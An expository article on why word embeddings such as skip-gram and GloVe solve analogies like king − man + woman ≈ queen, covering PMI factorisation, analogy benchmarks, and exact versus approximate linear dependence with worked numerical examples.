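# Word Analogies and Linear Structure in Embeddings: Exact and Approximate Relations

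## Word vectors, skip-gram training and the analogy test

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model learns for a word. The list has a fixed length d, usually a few hundred, and represents a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Words with similar neighbours in text tend to get arrows in similar directions, so dog should end up nearer to cat than to tree. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his co-authors reported that simple arithmetic on these vectors can also complete analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for man from the vector for king and adding the vector for woman gives a vector near the one for queen.

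If woman − man exactly equalled queen − king, the vectors for the four words would be the corners of a parallelogram. In practice the two differences are only approximately equal, and most of the dispute about word analogies is over how close they are and why.

### How skip-gram learns its vectors

The best-known vectors of this kind come from word2vec, a program that Mikolov's group at Google released in 2013. Its skip-gram model learns by predicting the words around a given word in a text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) picked a random number R between one and ten for each word and trained the model to predict the R words before it and the R words after it. The model was therefore trained to predict nearby words more often than distant ones.

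Skip-gram gives each word a word vector, used when the word is at the centre of the window, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour of the centre word. The model scores how well a centre word and a neighbour fit together by taking the dot product of the centre word's word vector and the neighbour's context vector (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). After training, most users keep only the word vectors.

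Turning these scores into a probability for every possible neighbour is slow, since each step then has to run through the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, swapped in an easier exercise, negative sampling. The model now only has to tell real word–neighbour pairs from fake ones. For every real pair, the program draws k random words as false neighbours (the "negatives") and nudges the vectors so as to raise

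$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_i)$$

Here $w$ is the word vector, $c$ is the context vector of the real neighbour, and $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the context vectors of the negatives. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma(w\cdot c)$ can serve as the model's probability that the pair is real. The first term grows as the probability for the real pair rises, and the other terms grow as the probabilities for the negative pairs fall.

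Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 negative samples per observed word pair useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew these samples in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, which worked better than raw frequencies or uniform sampling on every task they tried. The training procedure does not make it obvious what the finished vectors should look like. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, wrote that they "had to struggle quite a bit" to work out the rationale behind the equations.

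### What the dot products aim at

Later in 2014 the same two researchers worked out where the dot products would settle if nothing constrained them. The answer, which Levy and Goldberg give in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, involves a statistic that linguists had used for decades: pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance,

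$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose a small corpus yields a million word–neighbour pairs, with "crown" as the word in 1,000 of them and "royal" as the neighbour in 2,000. If the two were independent, they would appear together in about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If they actually appear together in 40, that is 20 times the chance rate, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. PMI is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they appear together less often.

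Now train on this corpus with k = 5, and for simplicity draw the negatives by plain frequency. Crown comes up 1,000 times and brings 5,000 negatives with it, of which about 10 will be royal. The model thus meets crown–royal 40 times as a real pair and 10 times as a fake. Its best policy is to call the pair real with probability 40/50 = 0.8, and $\sigma(x)=0.8$ when $x=\log 4\approx 1.39$. But log 4 is just log 20 − log 5. The general derivation follows the same route. Collect every part of the objective that involves one particular pair, treat the dot product as a free variable, set the derivative to zero, and out comes

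$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Levy and Goldberg describe skip-gram as implicit matrix factorisation. The matrix has a row for every word, a column for every context, and PMI − log k in each cell. Training fits two much thinner matrices, the word vectors and the context vectors, so that their product reproduces the large one. The log k shift is the same in every cell, so it cancels when one word vector is subtracted from another. Word2vec draws negative samples in proportion to word frequency raised to the 3/4 power, which changes P(c) in the PMI formula. This change also cancels because it depends only on the context.

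The equation holds only if each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires a d large enough to reproduce the whole table. Practical models don't meet this condition. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table has about 36 billion cells. At d = 1,000, the two sets of vectors contain some 380 million numbers, or one for every 95 cells, so a word vector can't produce the best dot product with all 189,533 context vectors at once. A smaller obstacle remains at any d, because two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match.

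The reconstruction error is the remaining difference between a dot product and its target. The objective weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones, so training tends to fit the frequent pairs well and leave larger errors on the rare ones.

Levy and Goldberg found that with k = 1, the objective was 31.4% away from its ideal value at d = 100, 29.4% at d = 500 and 7.4% at d = 1,000. With k = 15, it was only 7.8% away at d = 100. These figures describe the objective as a whole and don't show how far any particular dot product is from its PMI.

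GloVe, another widely used method, first counts how often each pair of words occurs together within a window of text. It then fits vectors by weighted least squares so that the dot product of two word vectors, plus a bias for each word, approximates the logarithm of the pair's count (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020, *Parallelograms revisited*).

### The analogy finding

The king and queen result predates skip-gram by a few months. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), found it in the vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time. Their test set had 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?".

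Mikolov and colleagues then designed skip-gram with this arithmetic in mind and wrote a larger test that also covers facts about the world, such as capitals and currencies. The table shows the percentage of its questions answered correctly using each set of vectors. The first three rows come from their paper. They had not yet introduced negative sampling, so they trained the skip-gram vectors in those rows with an earlier shortcut, the hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary in a tree. The last two rows come from the negative-sampling paper.

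| Vectors | d | Words of training text | Semantic | Syntactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Skip-gram, tree shortcut | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Skip-gram, tree shortcut | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Skip-gram, k = 5 | 300 | 1 billion | 54 | 63 | 59 |
| Skip-gram, k = 15 | 300 | 1 billion | 58 | 63 | 61 |

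The vocabulary behind the last two rows had 692,000 words, so a blind guess would almost never be right, and 60% accuracy is remarkable by comparison. The errors can be instructive. Given copper and Cu, one set of skip-gram vectors returned Au for gold but plutonium for uranium. Given Japan and sushi, it returned tapas for France.

In the first skip-gram paper, averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using the offset of a single pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. (An offset is the difference between two word vectors, such as queen − king.) If all pairs with the same relation had the same offset, averaging would change nothing, so the individual offsets must differ enough to cause wrong answers.

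Psychologists had used the same parallelogram model forty years earlier. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973) started from people's ratings of how dissimilar 30 mammals are, which fit reasonably well into a three-dimensional space. For a problem of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", they computed an ideal point, C + B − A, and predicted that people would prefer the animal closest to it. They gave 35 students thirty such problems, each with four possible answers. The students' first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

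### The standard test and its question sets

Since 2013 most work on word analogies has used one procedure, which goes as follows.

1. Take two word pairs with the same relation, a : a* and b : b*, and hide b*. For instance, man is to woman as king is to what?
2. Compute the target vector a* − a + b, here woman − man + king.
3. Compare the target with the vector of every word in the vocabulary by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles, and it takes no account of length.
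4. Strike the three input words a, a* and b from the list of candidates.
5. Take the remaining word with the highest cosine. It counts as correct only if it is exactly b*, so a synonym scores as a mistake.

These steps don't measure how far the target lies from b*. A correct answer shows only that no other eligible word is closer in angle, which can be true of a tight parallelogram or of a very loose one in a region with few words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out a related weakness. When a and a* are very similar, as scream and screaming are, their difference is short and the target stays close to b. The word chosen may then be b's nearest neighbour, which makes step 4 important.

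The test set that Mikolov and colleagues wrote, now usually called the Google set, has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic and 10,675 syntactic. The original paper lists fourteen relations, though later papers disagree about the number. Five are semantic (two kinds of capital city, currencies, American cities and their states, male and female terms) and nine are syntactic, such as plurals, comparatives and past tenses. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for each relation and combined them to make questions. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities.

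Building the Google set this way leaves it unbalanced across relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noted that the two capital-city relations supply 56.72% of the semantic questions. They found only one earlier study that reported accuracy for each relation, with accuracies ranging from 10.53% to 99.41%. The overall score on the Google set therefore depends heavily on which relations have the most questions.

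Their alternative, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflections (student : students), ten are derivations (life : lifeless), ten are lexicographic (sofa : couch, clean : dirty) and ten are encyclopedic (Athens : Greece, dog : bark). The inflection and derivation sets leave out words that can be more than one part of speech. Where several answers are reasonable, BATS accepts any of them.

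BATS is much harder than the Google set. The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, lists skip-gram scores of 61.0% on inflections, 26.5% on encyclopedic relations, 11.2% on derivations and 9.1% on lexicographic relations. The arithmetic therefore works well for some relations, especially capitals and regular inflections, but mostly fails for many others, and any explanation of why it works has to account for these failures too.

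### The puzzle

It is still odd that word vectors can solve analogies. Each term of the skip-gram objective contains one word vector and one context vector, so no term compares two word vectors, let alone four, and nobody gave the model lists of capitals or royal couples. Even the weaker claim that skip-gram gives similar words similar vectors was an intuition when Levy and Goldberg wrote, and they knew of no formal proof. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's older psychological model raises the same question because, as Peterson and colleagues observe, its animal space also encoded only how similar individual animals are.

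Mikolov's group wanted models on which vector arithmetic works and compared designs by their analogy scores, so they chose skip-gram partly because it did well on analogies. This selection explains a little of why the arithmetic works on skip-gram vectors. But the group was only choosing among training objectives, and skip-gram's objective has no term that rewards parallelograms.

A closer fit to the objective does not reliably produce better analogies either. Levy and Goldberg also used the rows of the PMI table directly as very long word vectors, after subtracting log k and setting negative cells to zero. These vectors came within 0.0001% of the ideal objective, far closer than skip-gram ever gets. On the mixed questions of the Google set, the best version scored 65.5%, against 61.9% for the best skip-gram vectors. On the purely grammatical set, it scored 46.6% against 62.7%. (These scores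 come from combining the cosines by multiplication; with the usual addition, they reported, skip-gram's lead on the grammatical questions was even wider.) They guessed that skip-gram benefits from giving extra weight to frequent pairs. If they are right, woman − man resembles queen − king partly because of the statistics of the text and partly because of how training distributes its errors when it compresses those statistics into d dimensions.

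## Exact and approximate linear dependence among vectors

The king and queen equation can be rearranged as woman − man + king − queen = 0, which means the four vectors are linearly dependent. A set of vectors is linearly dependent when some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. At least one of the vectors is then a combination of the others, as in queen = woman − man + king. If only all-zero coefficients give the zero vector, the vectors are linearly independent. The rank of a set is the largest number of linearly independent vectors in it.

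Affine dependence also requires the coefficients to sum to zero. Three points are affinely dependent when they lie on one line, and four when they lie in one plane. Adding the same vector t to every word vector changes the combination by t times the sum of the coefficients, which is zero, so the relation does not depend on where the origin is. Ordinary linear dependence may not survive such a shift. The vectors (1,0) and (2,0) are linearly dependent, but adding (0,1) to both gives (1,1) and (2,1), which are not.

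The exact analogy woman − man = queen − king can be written as woman − man + king − queen = 0. Its coefficients, +1, −1, +1 and −1, sum to zero, so it is an affine dependence. It can also be rearranged as king − man = queen − woman. In *Analogical Dissimilarity*, Miclet, Bayoudh and Delhay (2014) define four vectors as an analogy when they form a parallelogram. *A Generalized Parallelogram Rule for Proportional Analogies on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) credits Lepage and Couceiro with a version that doesn't use offsets, in which the two diagonals have the same midpoint, so the point halfway between woman and king is also halfway between man and queen.

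### How demanding a parallelogram is

At most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be linearly independent. Any 301 vectors in 300 dimensions are therefore exactly dependent, whether they represent words or are random. Quigley (2026) applies this to a whole vocabulary in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*. The rank of the embedding matrix can't exceed d, so 100,000 word vectors in 300 dimensions satisfy at least 99,700 independent linear relations. In Rumelhart and Abrahamson's three-dimensional animal space, any four animal vectors are exactly dependent.

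We can therefore learn almost nothing about meaning from the fact that a dependence exists. The dependence may involve hundreds of unrelated words, with whatever coefficients make the weighted sum of their vectors zero. An analogy is much more specific because it relates four particular words with coefficients fixed in advance.

Four word vectors can lie in one plane without forming a parallelogram. If man is at (0,0), woman at (1,0), king at (0,1) and queen at (2,1), the offsets woman − man = (1,0) and queen − king = (2,0) are parallel but differ in length, so the four points form a trapezoid. They satisfy the affine dependence 2(woman − man) − (queen − king) = 0, but an exact analogy requires (woman − man) − (queen − king) = 0.

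Trapezoids may be common in practice. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) predicts roughly parallel offsets for 984 sets of four words, but offsets of nearly equal length for only 210 of them. For the other 774, choosing the word whose offset had the most similar direction was correct 80.0% of the time. The parallelogram rule was correct for 65.2% of the 210, compared with 27% of all the analogies.

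Checking only the lengths of the sides fails for another reason. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) point out that in higher dimensions, opposite sides can be equal without the points forming a parallelogram. For example, if a paper parallelogram is folded along a diagonal, all four sides keep their lengths, but the corners no longer lie in a plane. Ethayarajh et al. therefore also require the points to be coplanar, which they check by testing whether the differences between one point and the other three have rank 2 or less. Strictly, these conditions must also exclude the case where the paper is folded completely flat, because the corners then lie in one plane and opposite sides are equal, but the sides cross.

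The table shows how many separate equations each of these conditions imposes on the fourth vector in 300 dimensions when the other three are fixed in general position.

| Relation among the four vectors | Equations on the fourth |
|---|---|
| Opposite sides equal in length | 2 |
| Linearly dependent | 297 |
| All in one plane | 298 |
| One given pair of sides parallel | 299 |
| Parallelogram | 300 |

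A parallelogram requires equality in all 300 coordinates. Skip-gram vectors come from a finite text, a random starting point and randomly drawn negative samples, and a small disturbance in any one coordinate breaks the equality. The last three relations in the middle of the table are hardly easier to satisfy by chance. *Determining Rank in the Presence of Error* (Stewart, 1992) explains that a matrix contaminated with error will generally have full rank even if the underlying matrix does not.

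Quigley tested for another kind of exact relation in 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors. For a given property, he looked for a linear function plus a constant that returns exactly 1 for every word with the property and exactly 0 for every other word. The properties came from people's descriptions of everyday things and from categories in WordNet, a lexical database. No property had an exact function. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant, the best property scored 0.25, and the medians ran from 0.51 to 0.89. But for most properties, a flat boundary still separated the words with the property from the words without it.

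### A worked example

Four coordinates are enough to show what changes when an exact relation becomes an approximate one. Let the second coordinate stand for female and the third for royal:

- man = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- woman = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- king = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- queen = (1, 1, 1, 0)

Here woman − man + king − queen is exactly zero, and the rank is 3. Since the first coordinate is 1 for every word, the coefficients of any linear dependence among the vectors sum to zero, so the dependence is affine.

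Quigley also derives a parallelogram from two yes-or-no properties, being a writer and being published. If four people cover all the combinations, and their vectors use the fewest dimensions needed to read off both properties exactly, this parallelogram is the only linear dependence. With three properties and eight people, the vectors have rank 4 and there are four independent parallelograms, which combine to give every other dependence. In these idealised cases, exact dependence does carry information, because its pattern follows from the properties.

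Now move queen to (1, 1, 1, 0.2). The determinant of the four vectors is 0.2 instead of zero, so the rank jumps to 4 and the exact dependence is gone. Rank would have jumped in the same way if queen had moved by a millionth. The residual, the vector left over in the analogy equation, is

$$r=\text{woman}-\text{man}+\text{king}-\text{queen}=(0,0,0,-0.2)$$

Its length is 0.2. Miclet and colleagues call this length the analogical dissimilarity of the four vectors. It equals the distance between the ideal fourth corner and the actual word's vector.

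A second way to see how close the vectors are to dependence is through singular values. Stack the four vectors as the rows of a matrix. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the length of the shortest vector that any combination of the rows can produce when the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Exact dependence means that $\sigma_{\min}=0$. The coefficients ½, −½, ½, −½ satisfy the condition on the squares, and they give half the residual, so

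$$\sigma_{\min}\le \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2}=0.1$$

The actual value is about 0.099, while the other three singular values are about 2.53, 1.00 and 0.80.

Both numbers can also be read as distances. By a theorem that Stewart attributes to Fischer, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the distance from the four vectors to the nearest linearly dependent set. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the individual shifts. The nearest exact parallelogram is at a distance of half the residual, and reaching it moves each word vector by a quarter of the residual. In the example these distances are 0.099 and 0.1, so the nearest dependent set is only slightly closer than the nearest parallelogram, but in general it can be much closer.

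### How much error the analogy test tolerates

Suppose the vocabulary also contains princess, at (1, 1, 0.6, 0). The target woman − man + king is (1, 1, 1, 0). Queen is 0.2 away from the target and princess is 0.4 away, so the analogy test still returns queen even though the exact relation no longer holds.

How large can the residual become before the answer changes? Take the version of the test that picks the word at the smallest Euclidean distance. Call the target t and the correct answer b\*, and let g be the distance from b\* to its nearest eligible rival. For any rival w, the triangle inequality gives

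$$\lVert t-w\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert b^*-w\rVert-\lVert t-b^*\rVert\ \ge\ g-\lVert r\rVert$$

The correct answer is at distance ‖r‖ from the target. It must win if ‖r‖ < g − ‖r‖, which is to say

$$\lVert r\rVert<\frac{g}{2}$$

So the analogy returns the right answer as long as the residual is less than half the distance from that answer to the nearest other candidate. In the example, queen and princess are √0.2 ≈ 0.447 apart, so a residual of 0.2 is just under the limit of 0.224. The standard test compares angles instead of distances, but the same argument applies because angles between vectors also obey the triangle inequality. The target is 6.6° from queen, which is less than 7.0°, half the angle between queen and princess.

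Because g is larger where words are sparse, a looser parallelogram can pass the test there. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that analogies hold despite reconstruction error partly because the notion of equality used in practice is looser.

The half-gap condition is a guarantee for the worst case, in which the residual points straight at the rival. If queen were at (1, 1, 1, 0.35), the guarantee would fail, since half the distance to princess would be only 0.27, but queen would still be closer to the target than princess. The full condition for beating a particular rival w is

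$$r\cdot\frac{w-b^*}{\lVert w-b^*\rVert}<\frac{\lVert w-b^*\rVert}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the component of the residual that points from the answer towards the rival. In 300 dimensions, the component of a random vector along a given direction is typically about 1/√300, or 6%, of its length. A large residual may therefore have little effect on the result if it does not tend to point towards other words. Among 100,000 rivals, the residual will have a larger component towards some, but the tolerable residual can still be much larger than half the gap.

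The input word b is a special case, because the residual does tend to point towards it. If the two offsets have equal length, then by the condition b\* ranks above b only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. The standard test's removal of b from the candidates therefore matters a great deal.

### Four ways to measure nearness

The most direct measure is the length of the residual divided by the length of an offset, which in the example is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. Dividing keeps the measure the same when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor. The ratio depends on which offset is used. If king were ten times as far from man as woman is, a residual of 0.2 would be 20% of the offset from man to woman but 2% of the offset from man to king. The ratio also doesn't include the distance to rival words, so it can't predict by itself whether the test will succeed.

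Most studies use the cosine between the two offsets, here 0.98. It ignores length altogether, so a trapezoid with one side twice as long as the other still scores a perfect 1. When the offsets do have equal length L, the cosine and the residual are linked by

$$\lVert r\rVert=L\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

When two offsets have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the residual is as long as either offset. Actual cosines are often lower. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured them on the BATS word pairs with Google's pretrained skip-gram vectors. The averages were 0.295 for inflections, 0.198 for encyclopedic relations, 0.156 for derivations and 0.031 for lexicographic relations. Even at 0.295, offsets of equal length leave a residual 1.19 times as long as either of them, so adding the offset to b moves it farther from the correct answer. Such a relation is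 a poor approximation to a parallelogram, though the offsets may still have a component in a common direction.

The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, measures how close the four vectors are to *some* linear dependence, which needn't be the analogy. It is zero if the vectors form a perfect trapezoid or if two of them are identical, and it is close to zero if two of the words are near-synonyms. For example, if sofa and couch are 0.05 apart, $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 0.036 for those two words together with any other two in the vocabulary. It is therefore best used to rule relations out. The parallelogram residual is at least $2\sigma_{\min}$ long, so a large $\sigma_{\min}$ means that there is no tight parallelogram, but a small $\sigma_{\min}$ doesn't mean that there is one.

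Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a chosen cut-off. Netlib's *Criterion for Determining the Numerical Rank* (2000), from an online library of numerical software, sets the cut-off at a tolerance ε times the largest singular value. In the example, ε = 0.05 gives a cut-off of 0.126 and rank 3, while ε = 0.01 gives a cut-off of 0.025 and rank 4. The criterion can also require a clear gap between the last value counted and the first one dropped, because otherwise a tiny disturbance might change the rank. Here the gap is a factor of about 8. Requiring a factor of 10 would leave the numerical rank undefined, because no gap in the list is that large.

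The default tolerance in NumPy's *linalg.matrix_rank*, the rank function of a widely used Python library, allows only for rounding errors in the arithmetic. The documentation suggests another tolerance for users who know of other sources of error. For the example, the default is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the function would report rank 4 even if queen's last coordinate were a trillionth. The default is therefore sensible for testing exact dependence, but users have to choose a larger tolerance to test for approximate dependence.

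| Measure | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual ÷ offset length | 0.20 | How close the rival words are |
| Cosine between offsets | 0.98 | Differences in offset length |
| Smallest singular value | 0.099 | Whether the near-dependence is the analogy |
| Numerical rank | 3 or 4 | Everything except which side of the cut-off a value falls |

Stewart says that "small" only has meaning relative to the size of the error, which has to be known from information outside the matrix. His example is a matrix with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, measured with an error of about 0.01. The data are consistent with a true rank of 1 but don't establish it, because 0.001 could equally be a real value too small to detect. Rescaling can change the conclusion. Multiplying the second row by 1,000 turns the matrix into the identity but raises the error to about 10, so even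 a true matrix of all zeros is consistent with the data.

The same reasoning applies to queen. If retraining on similar text typically changed the residual by 0.3, a residual of 0.2 would be compatible with an exact relation hidden by noise. If retraining changed it by only 0.01, the residual would be a stable property of the vectors and would need an explanation. We can't tell which case holds from the residual of a single training run.

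### Chains of analogies

Exact relations can be chained across any number of pairs without accumulating error. If man : woman matches king : queen exactly, and king : queen matches actor : actress exactly, then all three offsets are the same vector, so man : woman also matches actor : actress exactly.

When relations are approximate, residuals add up along a chain of word pairs. The residual between the first and third pairs is the vector sum of the residual between the first and second and the residual between the second and third, so its length is at most the sum of their lengths. Miclet and colleagues state this as a triangle inequality for analogical dissimilarity. Ten links with a residual of 0.2 each could add up to 2.0, twice the length of the offset woman − man, if every residual pointed the same way. If the residuals were at right angles to one another, the total would be 0.2 × √10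 ≈ 0.63, and opposing residuals could cancel completely. Two word pairs can therefore both be close to a third without being close to each other, and a long list of pairwise near-matches doesn't establish a single common direction.

Averaging offsets reduces the error. If every offset is a common vector plus its own unrelated error, the mean of ten offsets has about a third of the error of a single offset. That fits the ten-point gain in accuracy that Mikolov's group got from averaging the offsets of ten example pairs.

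### Near-parallelograms that arise by chance

A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about 10¹⁵ ordered triples, and each triple gives a target that a fourth word might happen to lie near. Miclet and colleagues note that the symmetries of analogy cut a brute-force search by a factor of eight, which still leaves more than 10¹⁴ cases. If only one in a billion of those had a word near its target by chance, there would be over 100,000 accidental near-parallelograms, and anyone searching the vocabulary for striking examples would find some.

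Cosines between offsets raise the same problem. In 300 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of 0.3 or more only about once in 18 million tries, but the vocabulary contains about 10 billion ordered word pairs. If the word vectors were pure noise, some 500 or 600 pairs that include neither man nor woman would have offsets with a cosine of 0.3 or more to woman − man. One pair with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence if somebody found it by searching. An average of 0.3 over fifty pairs chosen in advance for their meaning is far beyond what random directions would produce.

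Random directions are too weak a baseline, though, because word vectors cluster by topic and part of speech. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.000 between the offsets of completely random word pairs. For the encyclopedic relations, they also replaced only the first words with random ones and kept the second words, which tend to lie close together. The average rose to 0.204, slightly higher than the 0.198 for the true pairs. A fair baseline has to keep the words in their classes and break only the pairing, for instance by shuffling the second words within a relation.

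## The frequency-ratio explanation and its exact conditions

Skip-gram and GloVe both fit their vectors to counts of which words occur near which, so if the vectors form near-parallelograms, the counts may already contain the pattern. Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning, who published GloVe in 2014, conjectured what that pattern is. Write p(w|king) for the probability that a neighbour of king is the word w. Then king is to queen as man is to woman if

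$$\frac{p(w\mid\text{king})}{p(w\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(w\mid\text{man})}{p(w\mid\text{woman})}$$

for every word w in the vocabulary.

If "he" is four times as common near king as near queen, it should also be about four times as common near man as near woman. "Crown" is much rarer near man than near king, but that doesn't matter, because the conjecture only compares king with queen and man with woman, and both of those ratios could be close to 1. "Bee" fits less well, because queen bees make it far more common near queen than near king, but it is probably about as common near man as near woman.

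Ethayarajh et al. observe that other researchers kept repeating the conjecture without data or a proof. GloVe was designed around it, so there was no particular reason to expect it to hold for skip-gram. Ethayarajh et al. proved that it does hold for skip-gram if the fit is exact.

### From equal ratios to a parallelogram

The proof assumes that skip-gram reproduces its table exactly, so that the dot product of any word vector x with any context vector $w_c$ equals PMI(w, x) − log k. It also replaces "approximately equal" with "equal". For a single word w, the steps are as follows.

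1. Take logarithms of both sides:
$$\log p(w|\text{king})-\log p(w|\text{queen})=\log p(w|\text{man})-\log p(w|\text{woman})$$
2. PMI(w, x) is log p(w|x) − log p(w). Subtracting log p(w) from all four terms changes nothing, since it cancels on each side:
$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{king})-\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{queen})=\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{man})-\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{woman})$$
3. Replace each PMI with the dot product plus log k. The log k terms cancel too:
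$$w_c\cdot\text{king}-w_c\cdot\text{queen}=w_c\cdot\text{man}-w_c\cdot\text{woman}$$
4. Move everything to one side:
$$w_c\cdot(\text{woman}-\text{man}+\text{king}-\text{queen})=0$$

The vector in brackets is the residual r, so the two ratios for w are equal exactly when r is orthogonal to the context vector of w.

If the ratios match for every word, r is at right angles to every context vector. Now suppose that the context vectors span the space, which means that every vector in it is some combination of them. Then r is such a combination, say $r=\sum_w a_w w_c$, and

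$$r\cdot r=\sum_w a_w\,(w_c\cdot r)=0$$

Only the zero vector has zero length, so r = 0 and the parallelogram is exact. Conversely, if r = 0, then step 4 holds for every w. Each step can be reversed, so all the ratios match.

Only the first direction requires the context vectors to span the space. If they all lay in 299 of the 300 dimensions, r could point along the missing one, and the ratios would match without a parallelogram. With 100,000 context vectors in 300 dimensions, this is a mild assumption. The proof also assumes that training draws negative samples in proportion to word frequency. Word2vec raises the frequencies to the 3/4 power, but the effect cancels in step 3. GloVe's word biases needn't cancel, so an exact parallelogram in GloVe only requires the two ratios to differ by the same factor for every w.

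The same algebra shows what happens when neither the ratios nor the fit is exact. Let $\delta_w$ be the logarithm of the left-hand ratio divided by the right-hand one, and let $e_w$ be the combined reconstruction error in the four dot products with $w_c$. Step 4 becomes $w_c\cdot r=\delta_w+e_w$. If C is the matrix with the context vectors as its rows, then

$$\lVert r\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\delta+e\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(C)}$$

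where δ and e are the lists of $\delta_w$ and $e_w$ over the whole vocabulary. Near-equal ratios therefore give a short residual, provided that the reconstruction errors are small and the context vectors extend well into every direction. One badly matched word like bee would rule out an exact parallelogram. But it changes only one entry in 100,000, so it barely affects an approximate one.

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* tested a relative of the ratio condition on Wikipedia counts, before training any vectors. For two word pairs a, b and c, d, it computed p(w|a) − p(w|b) and p(w|c) − p(w|d) for every word w, then took the cosine between the two lists of differences. True pairs from BATS scored well above both random words and shuffled pairs. The cosine was 0.974 for refer : referred and agree : agreed, but only 0.0001 for monkey : infant and fox :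 cub, so part of the pattern is present in the counts, though very unevenly. The test is weaker than the ratio condition because differences between probabilities depend mostly on very common neighbours such as "the", while the conjecture requires a match for every word.

### The theorem on shifted PMI

The ratio condition involves the whole vocabulary. The main theorem of Ethayarajh et al. also involves how often the four words occur near one another. It uses a quantity that they call co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

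$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)$$

The csPMI of x and y equals log p(x|y) + log p(y|x), so it is high when each word makes up a large share of the other's neighbours. In the small corpus from the first section, royal accounts for 40 of crown's 1,000 pairs, and crown accounts for 40 of royal's 2,000. Their csPMI is log(0.04 × 0.02), or about −7.1.

Take a set of at least two ordered word pairs, and suppose that the vectors reproduce the skip-gram or GloVe table without error. The theorem states that a single offset leads from the first word to the second in every pair if and only if

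1. csPMI(x, y) is the same for every pair (x, y) in the set;
2. csPMI(x, a) = csPMI(y, b) for any two pairs (x, y) and (a, b);
3. for any two pairs, the rows of the table for the four words lie in one plane, so that subtracting one row from the other three leaves three linearly dependent rows.

For the usual example, the first two conditions are csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman) and csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman).

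The link to geometry is a formula for distance. Suppose that each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. Then

$$\lambda\lVert x-y\rVert^2=(x-y)\cdot(x_c-y_c)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,x)+\mathrm{PMI}(y,y)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)$$

Suppose also that every word has itself as a neighbour equally often, so that p(x, x) = ρ p(x) with the same ρ for all words. PMI(x, x) is then log ρ − log p(x), and the formula simplifies to

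$$\lambda\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2\log\rho-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)$$

The higher the csPMI of two words, the closer together their vectors are. Conditions 1 and 2 therefore make opposite sides of the quadrilateral equal in length, and condition 3 puts its four corners in one plane.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), responding in *Analogies Explained* to a 2018 version of Ethayarajh et al.'s paper, objected that in more than two dimensions, a quadrilateral with equal opposite sides need not be a parallelogram. The coplanarity condition resolves this objection except when the quadrilateral is flat but its sides cross. Ethayarajh et al. rule out that case by arguing that one direction would have to represent two opposite relations, male to female and female to male. This argument about meaning is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the three conditions.

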